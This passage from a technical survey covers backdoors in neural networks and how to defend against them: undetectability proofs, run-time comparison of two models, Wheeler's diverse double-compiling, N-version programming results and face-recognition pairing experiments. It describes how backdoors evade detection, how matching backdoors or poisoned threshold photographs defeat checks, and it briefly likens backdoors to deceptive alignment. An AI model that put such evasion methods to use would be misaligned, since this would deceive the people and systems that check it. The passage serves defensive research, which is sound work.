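where $d$ is the width of the layer's input, $k$ is the number of coordinates in the hidden direction, and $t$ is the number of output units whose weights the attacker changes. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and $t = 10$, so the expression comes to about 17. In the ResNet-18 networks that Choudhary and colleagues tested, $\theta$ was at least 419 times $k$, or about 9,200. They argue that this is compatible with the theorem because the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ does not grow with the width. That may be so, but it gives no assurance about a network of this size. At that strength, the backdoor accounts for about 95% of the squared change in the altered weights. A defender with the original weights could subtract them and see that most of the change lies along one direction.

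Even when the network is wide enough, researchers disagree about the choice of reference. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce a network with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must pass any network that classifies as a clean one does, however its weights were produced. This standard is reasonable for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a defender could be stricter. Anyone who has the original file can refuse every altered copy, and honest publishers seldom have a reason to add noise to finished weights.

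Eggen and colleagues present their own backdoor for ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that it is undetectable when the defender has no clean model for comparison.

### Why a run-time check escapes the proofs

These results all concern a tester who must find a triggered input or recognise a backdoor in the weights, but at run time the attacker supplies the triggered input. Suppose the contractor alters the last digits of a loan application that the bank ought to refuse. The backdoored model approves it. A second model without that backdoor receives an application almost identical to the original and refuses it, so the two disagree. No cryptographic assumption prevents this, because the defender didn't have to search for anything.

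Whether a defender who has caught one triggered input can use it to find others depends on the backdoor. With the signature-type backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, but the run-time check will still catch the next one in the same way. With their single-layer constructions, one example is enough to trigger the backdoor on any other input, so the defender could test other models for the same backdoor offline.

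The second model must also classify the triggered input correctly. Models often misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. An attacker who can study the second model could try to combine such an alteration with the trigger. If this worked, both models would output the attacker's target class, although only one has a backdoor.

### Recognising a triggered input without a second model

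A second model is expensive, so it is worth asking whether the defender could recognise a triggered input with the suspect model alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model $f$ from some class of models.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
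3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect everything inside the model but has no clean model to compare it with. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. For example, the attacker could start with a model that already has an oddity at $x^*$ and produce $f^*$ by removing the oddity. The defender couldn't know which version was the original.

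With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". To achieve this, the defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect model, learns from them what the answer to the given input should be, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample contains only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so it has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any on which $f^*$ and $f$ differ. In effect, the defender makes a clean reference model out of the suspect model's own answers.

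The proof shows that the defender wins with probability at least about $1 - 15d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, this is 99.85%. If it affects one in 10,000, the bound guarantees nothing. This defence is therefore easier when the backdoor is rarer, even though rarer backdoors are harder to detect with offline tests.

However, the general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that it has an efficient version for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, an even faster defence only checks whether the input ends up unusually deep in the tree. But for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include practical neural networks, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing. This proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability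 obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

This negative result shows why a second model is useful. The scrambling hides how $f$ would have answered $x^*$. A defender who could run $f$ would win immediately, since $f$ and $f^*$ differ on the trigger by definition. An independently trained model is an imperfect substitute for $f$, but the defender doesn't have to learn or extract it from the suspect model.

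Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying for that problem, because a similar learning process would have produced it. The same worry applies to a second model trained much like the first.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

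Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, defend against backdoors without first detecting them, which they compare to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Their defense avoids running the suspect model on the input that the attacker chose.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to a few questions, including 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The user then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42, the right answer. Each question on its own is random, so it is unlikely to be one the program gets wrong. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error even less likely.

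The attacker may choose the input here, unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues. The defender needs only query access. The method also improves on randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over inputs near the given one. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all of those nearby inputs, but can't corrupt its answers on most random inputs without ruining its accuracy.

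The method requires the right answers to have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks where the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a group that includes shallow decision trees. They guarantee an answer that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, which is weaker than guaranteeing the right answer to a particular question. It is hard to see what the equivalent of 17 + 60 would be for a photograph of Bruce Lee. Where the method applies, it works on each model separately, so matching backdoors don't defeat it as they can defeat a comparison of two models.

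### What a run-time comparison still misses

Matching backdoors still defeat a run-time check. With signature-type triggers, they are very unlikely to arise by coincidence, because two attackers would have to pick the same secret key. But one contractor who trained both models could use the same key twice. The defender can't rule this out by testing the models beforehand, so they have to rely on evidence about where the models came from and who had access to them.

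The alarm also comes only once an attack is under way. If the bank pays out the loan before anyone looks at the disagreement, the attacker already has the money and may need to succeed only once. To prevent this, the bank has to hold the payment until someone has checked the application, or refuse the application automatically. It must do the same for every ordinary disagreement between the models, so honest applicants will sometimes be delayed or refused.

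## Evidence from software: checking one program against another

Engineers were comparing suspect programs with each other long before anyone planted backdoors in neural networks. One of their results supports doing the same with models, and another is a reason for caution. A compiler that may itself have a backdoor can still expose a backdoor in another compiler. But when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs fail on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance.

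### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a computer runs. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version builds the next. Karger and Schell, who examined the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, pointed out in 1974 that a backdoor could persist from one version to the next this way. Ken Thompson made the attack famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2009) describes how Thompson carried it out.

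Thompson changed the Unix C compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in for him. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled its own source. He could then delete both from the source, and every compiler built from the clean source with the corrupted compiler would still have the backdoor. Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool that displays machine code in readable form, to hide the extra instructions. He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and they never detected it.

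This backdoor has two triggers, the source code of the login program and the source code of the compiler. The compiler compiles every other program correctly, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor, much as they miss one in a face-recognition model.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's check, which he calls diverse double-compiling, develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The simplest case is a suspect compiler $A$ whose supplier says that it was built from source code $s$ by a compiler that also came from $s$. The defender needs $A$, $s$ and a second compiler $T$, and proceeds as follows:

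1. Compile $s$ with $T$. The result is a new compiler, $B$.
2. Compile $s$ again, this time with $B$. The result is another compiler, $C$.
3. Compare $C$ with $A$, bit for bit.

If $C$ and $A$ are identical, the machine code of $A$ implements $s$. If the supplier built $A$ with an older version of the compiler, the defender compiles the older version's source in step 1 and $s$ in step 2.

This works because $B$ should behave like $A$, even though its machine code will look quite different because $T$ has its own way of translating source code. Wheeler says that people often wrongly assume the method needs two different compilers to produce the same machine code, which would almost never happen. If two C compilers each translate a program that prints 2 + 2, the two translations will differ, but both will print 4. When the program is itself a compiler, its output is machine code. $B$ and an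 untampered $A$ both follow the instructions in $s$, so they should produce the same machine code from the same input.

Suppose that $A$ has Thompson's backdoor and $T$ does not. $T$ translates $s$ without adding anything, so $B$ is clean, and so is $C$. $A$ contains extra instructions that $C$ lacks, so the two do not match.

Wheeler recommends that, before any of this, the defender compile $s$ with $A$ itself to see whether the result is $A$. This check is a control. If the result differs from $A$, the defender probably has the wrong settings or files, and a later mismatch would be weak evidence of a backdoor. A match doesn't rule out a backdoor, because Thompson's compiler would reinsert its own and pass.

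### What the second compiler has to get right

Wheeler calls $T$ the "trusted" compiler, but the proof requires it to translate only one program correctly, the source code in step 1. $T$ can be slow, lack most features of the language, and have many bugs. It can even have a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this compilation. The proof also assumes that the source code, when correctly compiled, gives a compiler that can translate $s$ correctly, and that nobody has tampered with the computers or the comparison tool.

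If a fault in $T$ does affect the compilation, the proof no longer applies, but the defender will usually find out because the fault will normally change $C$ and make the comparison fail. This may wrongly cast suspicion on an uncorrupted $A$. A corrupted $A$ would pass only if the fault produced exactly the same corruption in $C$, which could happen if $T$ also descended from Thompson's compiler. This is the compiler equivalent of matching backdoors. A different backdoor in $T$, such as one that reacts only to a banking program, does no harm.

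A second proof shows that an honest $A$ will always match if the compiler in step 2 always gives the same output for the same input. $T$ doesn't have to meet this condition. A mismatch therefore means that one of the assumptions is false. Sabotage is one possible reason, and another is that someone added unused data to the end of the file.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. In the test with tcc, a small C compiler, the method detected an ordinary bug in how tcc handled certain 8-bit values.

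The defender also has the advantage of choosing $T$ after the attacker has finished. They can write it themselves, keep it secret, or repeat the check with several compilers, and the attacker would have to corrupt all of them in advance.

### Why neural networks don't allow the same test

A neural network has no equivalent of $s$. A compiler's source code specifies what it should do with every program. The closest thing for a neural network is the training recipe, meaning the code, data, settings and random numbers. This recipe fixes the weights only if training is exactly repeatable, and it rarely is. Wheeler lists several things that make some compilers unrepeatable, including random-number generators and the order in which parallel parts of a program run. Compiler developers can usually control these. Training has the same problems on a much larger scale. It normally starts from random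 weights and takes the data in random order, and parallel processors may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Small early differences can lead to quite different final weights.

If a developer removed all of this randomness, a customer could repeat the training and check whether the weights were identical. A match would show that a contractor had followed the recipe and hadn't added any poisoned examples. The customer would have to choose the random numbers, though, because two of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed involve tampering only with those numbers. Repeating the training would also take as much compute as the original run.

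Even then, the customer would learn nothing about poison in the dataset, because the second training run would reproduce the backdoor. Wheeler's check has the same limitation. It shows that the machine code matches the source code, but the source code could be malicious. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft Visual Studio that quietly added data-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, which the check would typically not detect. Programmers can at least read a compiler's source code and look for anything suspicious, but it is much harder to search a language model's training data for a few hundred poisoned documents.

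Defenders therefore have to compare the two models' behavior rather than their weights, which is much harder. Wheeler's check uses $T$ for only one compilation job, so $T$ can be a poor compiler in every other respect. A second model, however, has to give good answers on every input the defender wants to check.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have used this kind of comparison in critical systems for decades, under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the system runs all the programs on each input, and a voting program picks the majority answer. With only two programs, the system can still react when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs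 disagreed.

Predictions of such systems' reliability were generally based on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Under this assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, were told not to discuss the project with each other, and emailed their questions about the specification.

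Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million inputs would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

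Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, that number would have been about 127. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

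Some pairs were much worse than the total suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed together. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs where the Virginia program failed, so an engineer who used this pair would have had no correct answer for any of them.

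About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but sometimes gives the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. People make mistakes like these without any contact with each other.

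### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticised the experiment for years, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that better development methods would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments, though they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. The 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. Knight and Leveson also cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that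 made programs fail together. This makes sense if the people who design the tests overlook the same things as the programmers.

The critics also said that their own experiment at UCLA had given different results, with very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted faults in the code but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. Knight and Leveson also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Kelly and the other researchers in that experiment also found that the programs did not fail independently.

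Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument on these points. Joseph's other objection, that they counted programs as failing together even if the wrong answers were different, matters more when the aim is to detect a fault. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no correct majority has failed either way. That is true of a system that has to keep working, but a check that only has to raise an alarm can do so when two programs give different wrong answers. The number of shared failures is therefore an upper limit on the number that a comparison of two programs would miss. The true number may not be much lower, though. Knight and Leveson got the same figures when they repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, and two programs that are wrong about the same true-or-false result must give the same answer.

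The experiment used small programs, of up to about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this one task. They did not show that a second program is useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), notes that groups of three programs from the experiment, voting by majority, were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs. Without independence, nobody can work out a pair's reliability by multiplying the two programs' failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot easily establish it for the most critical systems either, because the failure rates those systems require are too low to measure.

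Cost used to limit the use of N-version programming, because N programs cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

### Why independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams that never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the versions of a program that different teams might write, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. If we pick two versions at random, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

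$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $E$ is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is the variance of $\theta$, which measures how much the difficulty varies. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs defeat half of all versions and the rest defeat none:

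| | Hard inputs (1%) | Other inputs (99%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Both versions fail | 25% | 0% | 0.25% |

If the two versions failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of them. The true figure is 100 times higher, even though neither version was copied from the other and they do fail independently on any particular hard input. The first version fails only on hard inputs, so when it fails, the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.5% to 50%.

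Adding versions improves reliability less than it would if versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on about 0.02% of inputs, and the majority vote must fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes 17 when some inputs are harder than others to the degree the example assumes. If more than half of all possible versions fail on a particular input, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

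The model explains the pattern but can't predict how reliable a particular pair will be. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, an engineer would need many versions to estimate $\theta(x)$, and most projects can barely afford two.

### Using deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own hard inputs. If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the shares of versions that fail on $x$ under methods A and B, then

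$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

In the example above, suppose that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, which defeat half of its versions. The result depends on how many of method A's hard inputs are also hard under method B:

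| Hard inputs in common | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.25% |
| Half | 0.125% |
| One in 100 | 0.0025%, as independence predicts |
| None | 0% |

Using different methods helps only if it changes which inputs are hard to handle correctly. The UCLA teams wrote in six programming languages, but Knight and Leveson argue that the 64-page specification determined so much of the design that the programs were nearly the same apart from syntax. A different language also wouldn't help a programmer who had forgotten that the angle could be 180 degrees.

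### Accidental faults and planted ones

These results are about accidental mistakes, and two AI models can make the same mistakes too. This partly helps a defender who is looking for backdoors, because two clean models that give the same wrong answer don't raise a false alarm. If each model is wrong on 0.5% of inputs and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on almost 1% of inputs. If they share half of their mistakes and give the same wrong answer each time, they disagree on only 0.5%. The comparison then catches fewer ordinary errors, but the defender has fewer alarms to investigate.

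A backdoor comes from an attacker's choice of trigger rather than from a hard input, and two attackers who don't know about each other have little reason to choose the same trigger. Wheeler similarly argues, about his own method, that two programmers may easily misread the same part of a specification but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. Knight and Leveson's results therefore don't show that separately developed models will have matching backdoors.

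Eckhardt and Lee's formula still applies if $\theta(x)$ is the share of available models that go wrong on input $x$. When every attacker uses a different trigger, each trigger works on very few models, and a second model chosen at random will almost certainly disagree with the backdoored one on its trigger. But if half of all developers have trained on the same poisoned dataset, $\theta$ is 50% on inputs with that dataset's trigger, as it was on the hard inputs in the example. If one model has the backdoor, a second model chosen at random then has a 50% chance of having it too.

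The two kinds of fault also call for different kinds of variety. A different architecture might change which photographs a face-recognition model gets wrong, but two models trained on the same poisoned photographs can still learn the same trigger. To avoid matching backdoors, the defender needs models that don't share a dataset, a base model or a contractor. Choosing the second model late and keeping the choice secret, as Wheeler suggests for compilers, would make it harder for an attacker to target both models. It would not help if both developers had already used a dataset that was poisoned years earlier.

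## Experiments with pairs of face-recognition models

Unnervik and colleagues tested whether comparing two face-recognition models during use can reveal a backdoor in either, even when both have one. They presented the work as a poster in December 2024 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

Face-recognition models output embeddings rather than names, so a defender can't just check whether two models' outputs match. The numbers in one model's embeddings have no fixed relation to the numbers in another's. When Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) compared embeddings from different models directly in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, the closest match was the right person less than 1% of the time. Unnervik and colleagues therefore convert one model's embeddings before comparing them.

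### How the check works

The check has four steps for each photograph that arrives:

1. Both models turn the photograph into an embedding.
2. A conversion layer turns the probe model's embedding into the form that the reference model uses.
3. A program measures how similar the converted embedding is to the reference model's own.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

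The conversion is linear. If the probe model's embedding is a list of $N$ numbers, $\mathbf{e}_{\text{prb}}$, and the reference model's is a list of $M$ numbers, $\mathbf{e}_{\text{ref}}$, the converted embedding is

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{conv}} = W\mathbf{e}_{\text{prb}} + \mathbf{c}$$

where $W$ is a table of $M \times N$ numbers and $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of $M$ numbers. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of the probe model's numbers, plus a constant. The program then calculates the cosine similarity:

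$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{e}_{\text{conv}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_{\text{conv}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Unnervik and colleagues found $W$ and $\mathbf{c}$ by running photographs from FFHQ, a public collection of about 70,000 faces, through both models and adjusting the layer to maximize the similarities. The photographs didn't need names, because the layer only has to make the two outputs for each photograph agree. Each embedding has 512 numbers, so the layer has 262,656 parameters. But each photograph supplies 512 numbers to match, and about 13,000 photographs were enough. Training took seconds on one consumer graphics card.

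The defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean photographs to flag. For a "1% threshold", the defender runs a fresh set of clean photographs through the pair and picks the similarity that 1% of them fall below. A 5% threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms.

When the models agree, the system can use the better model's embedding or an average of the two. Unnervik notes that an alarm also gives the defender some evidence, since the photograph probably contains the trigger and the two embeddings point to two people, probably the impersonator and the victim.

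### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings contained two numbers instead of 512. The probe model gives one stranger's photograph the embedding (1, 0), and the reference model gives it (0, −1). For a second stranger, the embeddings are (0, 1) and (1, 0). If we leave out the constant, these two photographs determine the conversion:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

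It turns $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$, which is a quarter turn clockwise. The defender can now use it on people who were not in the training photographs:

| Photograph | Probe model | Converted | Reference model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.96 |
| Atkinson | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 |
| Lee with checkerboard, only the probe model backdoored | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.80 |
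| Lee with checkerboard, matching backdoors | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the check flags only the third photograph. Without the conversion, Lee's ordinary photograph would have had a similarity of −0.28 and set off a false alarm.

### Why a linear conversion is enough

Training teaches a face-recognition model to place the embeddings of two photographs close together if they show the same person and far apart if they show different people. Rotating all the embeddings together changes none of these distances, so training does not favor any orientation. If two models learned exactly the same distances, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) would convert one model's embeddings into the other's. Real models learn slightly different distances, and a general linear conversion can correct for some of the differences because it can also stretch and shear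 the embeddings.

*Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) tested linear conversions between the embeddings of ten models with various architectures, training datasets and training objectives. At a setting that wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of photographs of different people, a single model correctly accepted 96% of pairs of the same person on average. This fell to 95% when one embedding in each pair was converted from another model's, and to 91% when the conversion could only rotate. For many pairs of models, a rotation fitted to 256 photographs worked almost as well as one fitted to all 11,856.

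*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) offers some theory for why a linear conversion can work. It gives conditions under which two models must learn the same representations up to a linear transformation. Rubab and colleagues explain this geometrically. Faces vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, expression and lighting, so a model's embeddings of them lie close to a curved surface with relatively few dimensions. A small part of a curved surface is nearly flat, as a city is on the globe, and a linear conversion can line up two flat pieces. Rubab and colleagues also tried more flexible conversions, but these improved the results only a little.

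In experiments by Rubab and colleagues, the closest match between face-recognition models was the right person 97% of the time after a linear conversion of the embeddings. This seems to contradict Bhatta and colleagues, who had found that even separately trained copies of the same architecture produce incompatible embeddings. They saw this as a security benefit, because an organisation whose embeddings were stolen could make them useless by switching to another copy. Both findings can be true if the embeddings are incompatible only until someone converts them.

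Linear conversion works less well for models that were not trained to tell people apart. Converting embeddings from SAM, which outlines objects in images, to InternVL3, which handles images and text, gave the right person only 40% to 64% of the time, even with the best of three fitting methods. Across the general-purpose models, reversing the direction of conversion changed accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average.

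These results are averages over ordinary photographs, and a good average is not enough for pairing to work. The threshold depends on the roughly 1% of clean photographs on which the models agree least. If the similarity scores for those photographs are very low, the threshold has to be low too, and triggered photographs can then score above it and go undetected.

### Why the photographs must be trustworthy

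An attacker could tamper with the clean photographs that the method relies on. Suppose that 2% of the photographs used to choose the threshold contain the attacker's trigger, and that these all have lower similarities than the clean ones. A defender who sets the threshold to flag 1% of this set will flag only half of the triggered photographs, so the check will miss about half of the attacks that use this trigger.

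Tampering with the photographs that train the conversion layer would probably be less effective. The layer receives only embeddings, so if the backdoored model gives a photograph of Lee with a checkerboard the same embedding as one of Atkinson, the layer can't convert it to Lee without also converting genuine photographs of Atkinson to Lee. An attacker would have a better chance if the backdoor moved Lee's embedding only part of the way towards Atkinson's, because few genuine photographs might have embeddings between theirs.

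The photographs should also resemble those the system will receive. When Rubab and colleagues fitted conversions on controlled frontal portraits and tested them on news photographs, face-recognition models still found the right person about 95% of the time. For general-purpose models, the rate was 39%, compared with 73% on other portraits from the original collection. For both reasons, photographs that the defender takes with the system's own camera are a better choice than a public collection.

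### The models and their backdoors

Unnervik and colleagues used two architectures. They trained FaceNet themselves on CASIA-WebFace, which contains almost 500,000 photographs, once without a backdoor and many times with one. For the other, they used an off-the-shelf InsightFace model. As far as they could tell, its developers had trained it on 42 million photographs of 600,000 people. They assumed that it was clean and didn't add a backdoor to it.

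The backdoors were all one-to-one, with an impersonator and a victim chosen at random for each network. One trigger was a large checkerboard placed roughly over the cheek, and the other was a small white square around a black pixel in the centre of the face. The average attack success rate was 98.74% for the large trigger but 39.35% for the small one, with big differences between networks. The small trigger is harder to learn because the network has to give two nearly identical photographs very different embeddings.

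Unnervik and colleagues kept only networks that scored at least 80% on clean accuracy, on attack success rate, and on recognising the impersonator and the victim without the trigger. This left 23 FaceNets with the large trigger and six with the small one. To get those six, they had to run more experiments and extend training from about 100 passes through the data to as many as 500.

Unnervik lists the combinations tested in the instructions for the published code. There was only one clean FaceNet and one InsightFace model, so neither could be paired with another of its kind. When both models had backdoors, each test used photographs with the trigger for only one of them. The paper groups its results by pattern, so both models had probably learned the same pattern, but with different impersonators and victims. Since the impersonator counts as part of the trigger, these pairs belong to case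 3, and only one backdoor should have been active at a time. Unnervik and colleagues also tested pairs of clean models on the triggered photographs, which should not raise an alarm there.

### Misses and false alarms

The table gives the percentage of triggered photographs that the check missed at each threshold. "(B)" marks a backdoored model.

| Trigger | Reference model | Probe model | 0.1% threshold | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
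|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet (B) | 76.53 | 31.17 | 1.99 |
| Large | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet | 14.48 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Large | FaceNet | FaceNet (B) | 43.31 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| Large | FaceNet (B) | InsightFace | 75.60 | 36.63 | 1.93 |
| Large | InsightFace | FaceNet (B) | 91.25 | 49.30 | 12.78 |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet (B) | 42.88 | 12.24 | 3.61 |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | FaceNet | 47.40 | 11.10 | 4.22 |
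| Small | FaceNet | FaceNet (B) | 36.96 | 13.21 | 4.43 |
| Small | FaceNet (B) | InsightFace | 80.03 | 33.16 | 4.88 |
| Small | InsightFace | FaceNet (B) | 77.17 | 32.38 | 6.55 |

Comparing two backdoored FaceNets can expose the backdoors in both. At the 5% threshold, the comparison missed about 2% of photographs with the large trigger and 4% with the small one. At the 1% threshold, it missed 31% with the large trigger and 12% with the small one. At the 0.1% threshold, most pairs missed between 40% and 90% of attacks, so that threshold is too lenient to be very useful.

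When neither model had a backdoor, any alarm was false. The next table gives the percentage of photographs with a checkerboard or small square that clean pairs flagged:

| Pattern | Reference model | Probe model | 0.1% threshold | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | FaceNet | InsightFace | 0.00 | 4.17 | 31.10 |
| Large | InsightFace | FaceNet | 0.00 | 2.01 | 26.85 |
| Small | FaceNet | InsightFace | 0.00 | 1.67 | 29.17 |
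| Small | InsightFace | FaceNet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.33 |

At the 5% threshold, a clean pair flagged up to 31% of these photographs, even though neither model had a backdoor for the pattern to activate. Covering part of a face can make two clean models disagree, so some of the alarms from backdoored pairs probably had the same cause. Even so, with FaceNet as the reference model and InsightFace as the probe model, backdooring FaceNet raised the share of photographs with the checkerboard that were flagged at the 1% threshold from about 4% to 63%.

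The high false-alarm rate may also be partly due to a difference between datasets. Unnervik and colleagues set the thresholds on photographs from FFHQ, but the photographs with patterns came from CASIA-WebFace. If the models agree less on CASIA-WebFace, even its ordinary photographs would set off false alarms more than 5% of the time at the 5% threshold. The tables give no rate for those ordinary photographs, so the effect of the pattern can't be separated from the effect of the dataset.

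### What the false alarms cost in use

Suppose that a building's entrance system processes 10,000 photographs and one is an attack. If the clean photographs resemble those used to set the threshold, two backdoored FaceNets would perform as follows:

| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching the attack, large trigger | Chance of catching the attack, small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | 23% | 57% |
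| 1% | About 100 | 69% | 88% |
| 5% | About 500 | 98% | 96% |

At the 5% threshold, the system almost certainly catches the attack, but the attack is one of about 500 alarms. If a guard spends half a minute on each, checking them all takes more than four hours. At the 1% threshold, checking takes about 50 minutes, but an attacker with the large trigger goes undetected almost a third of the time.
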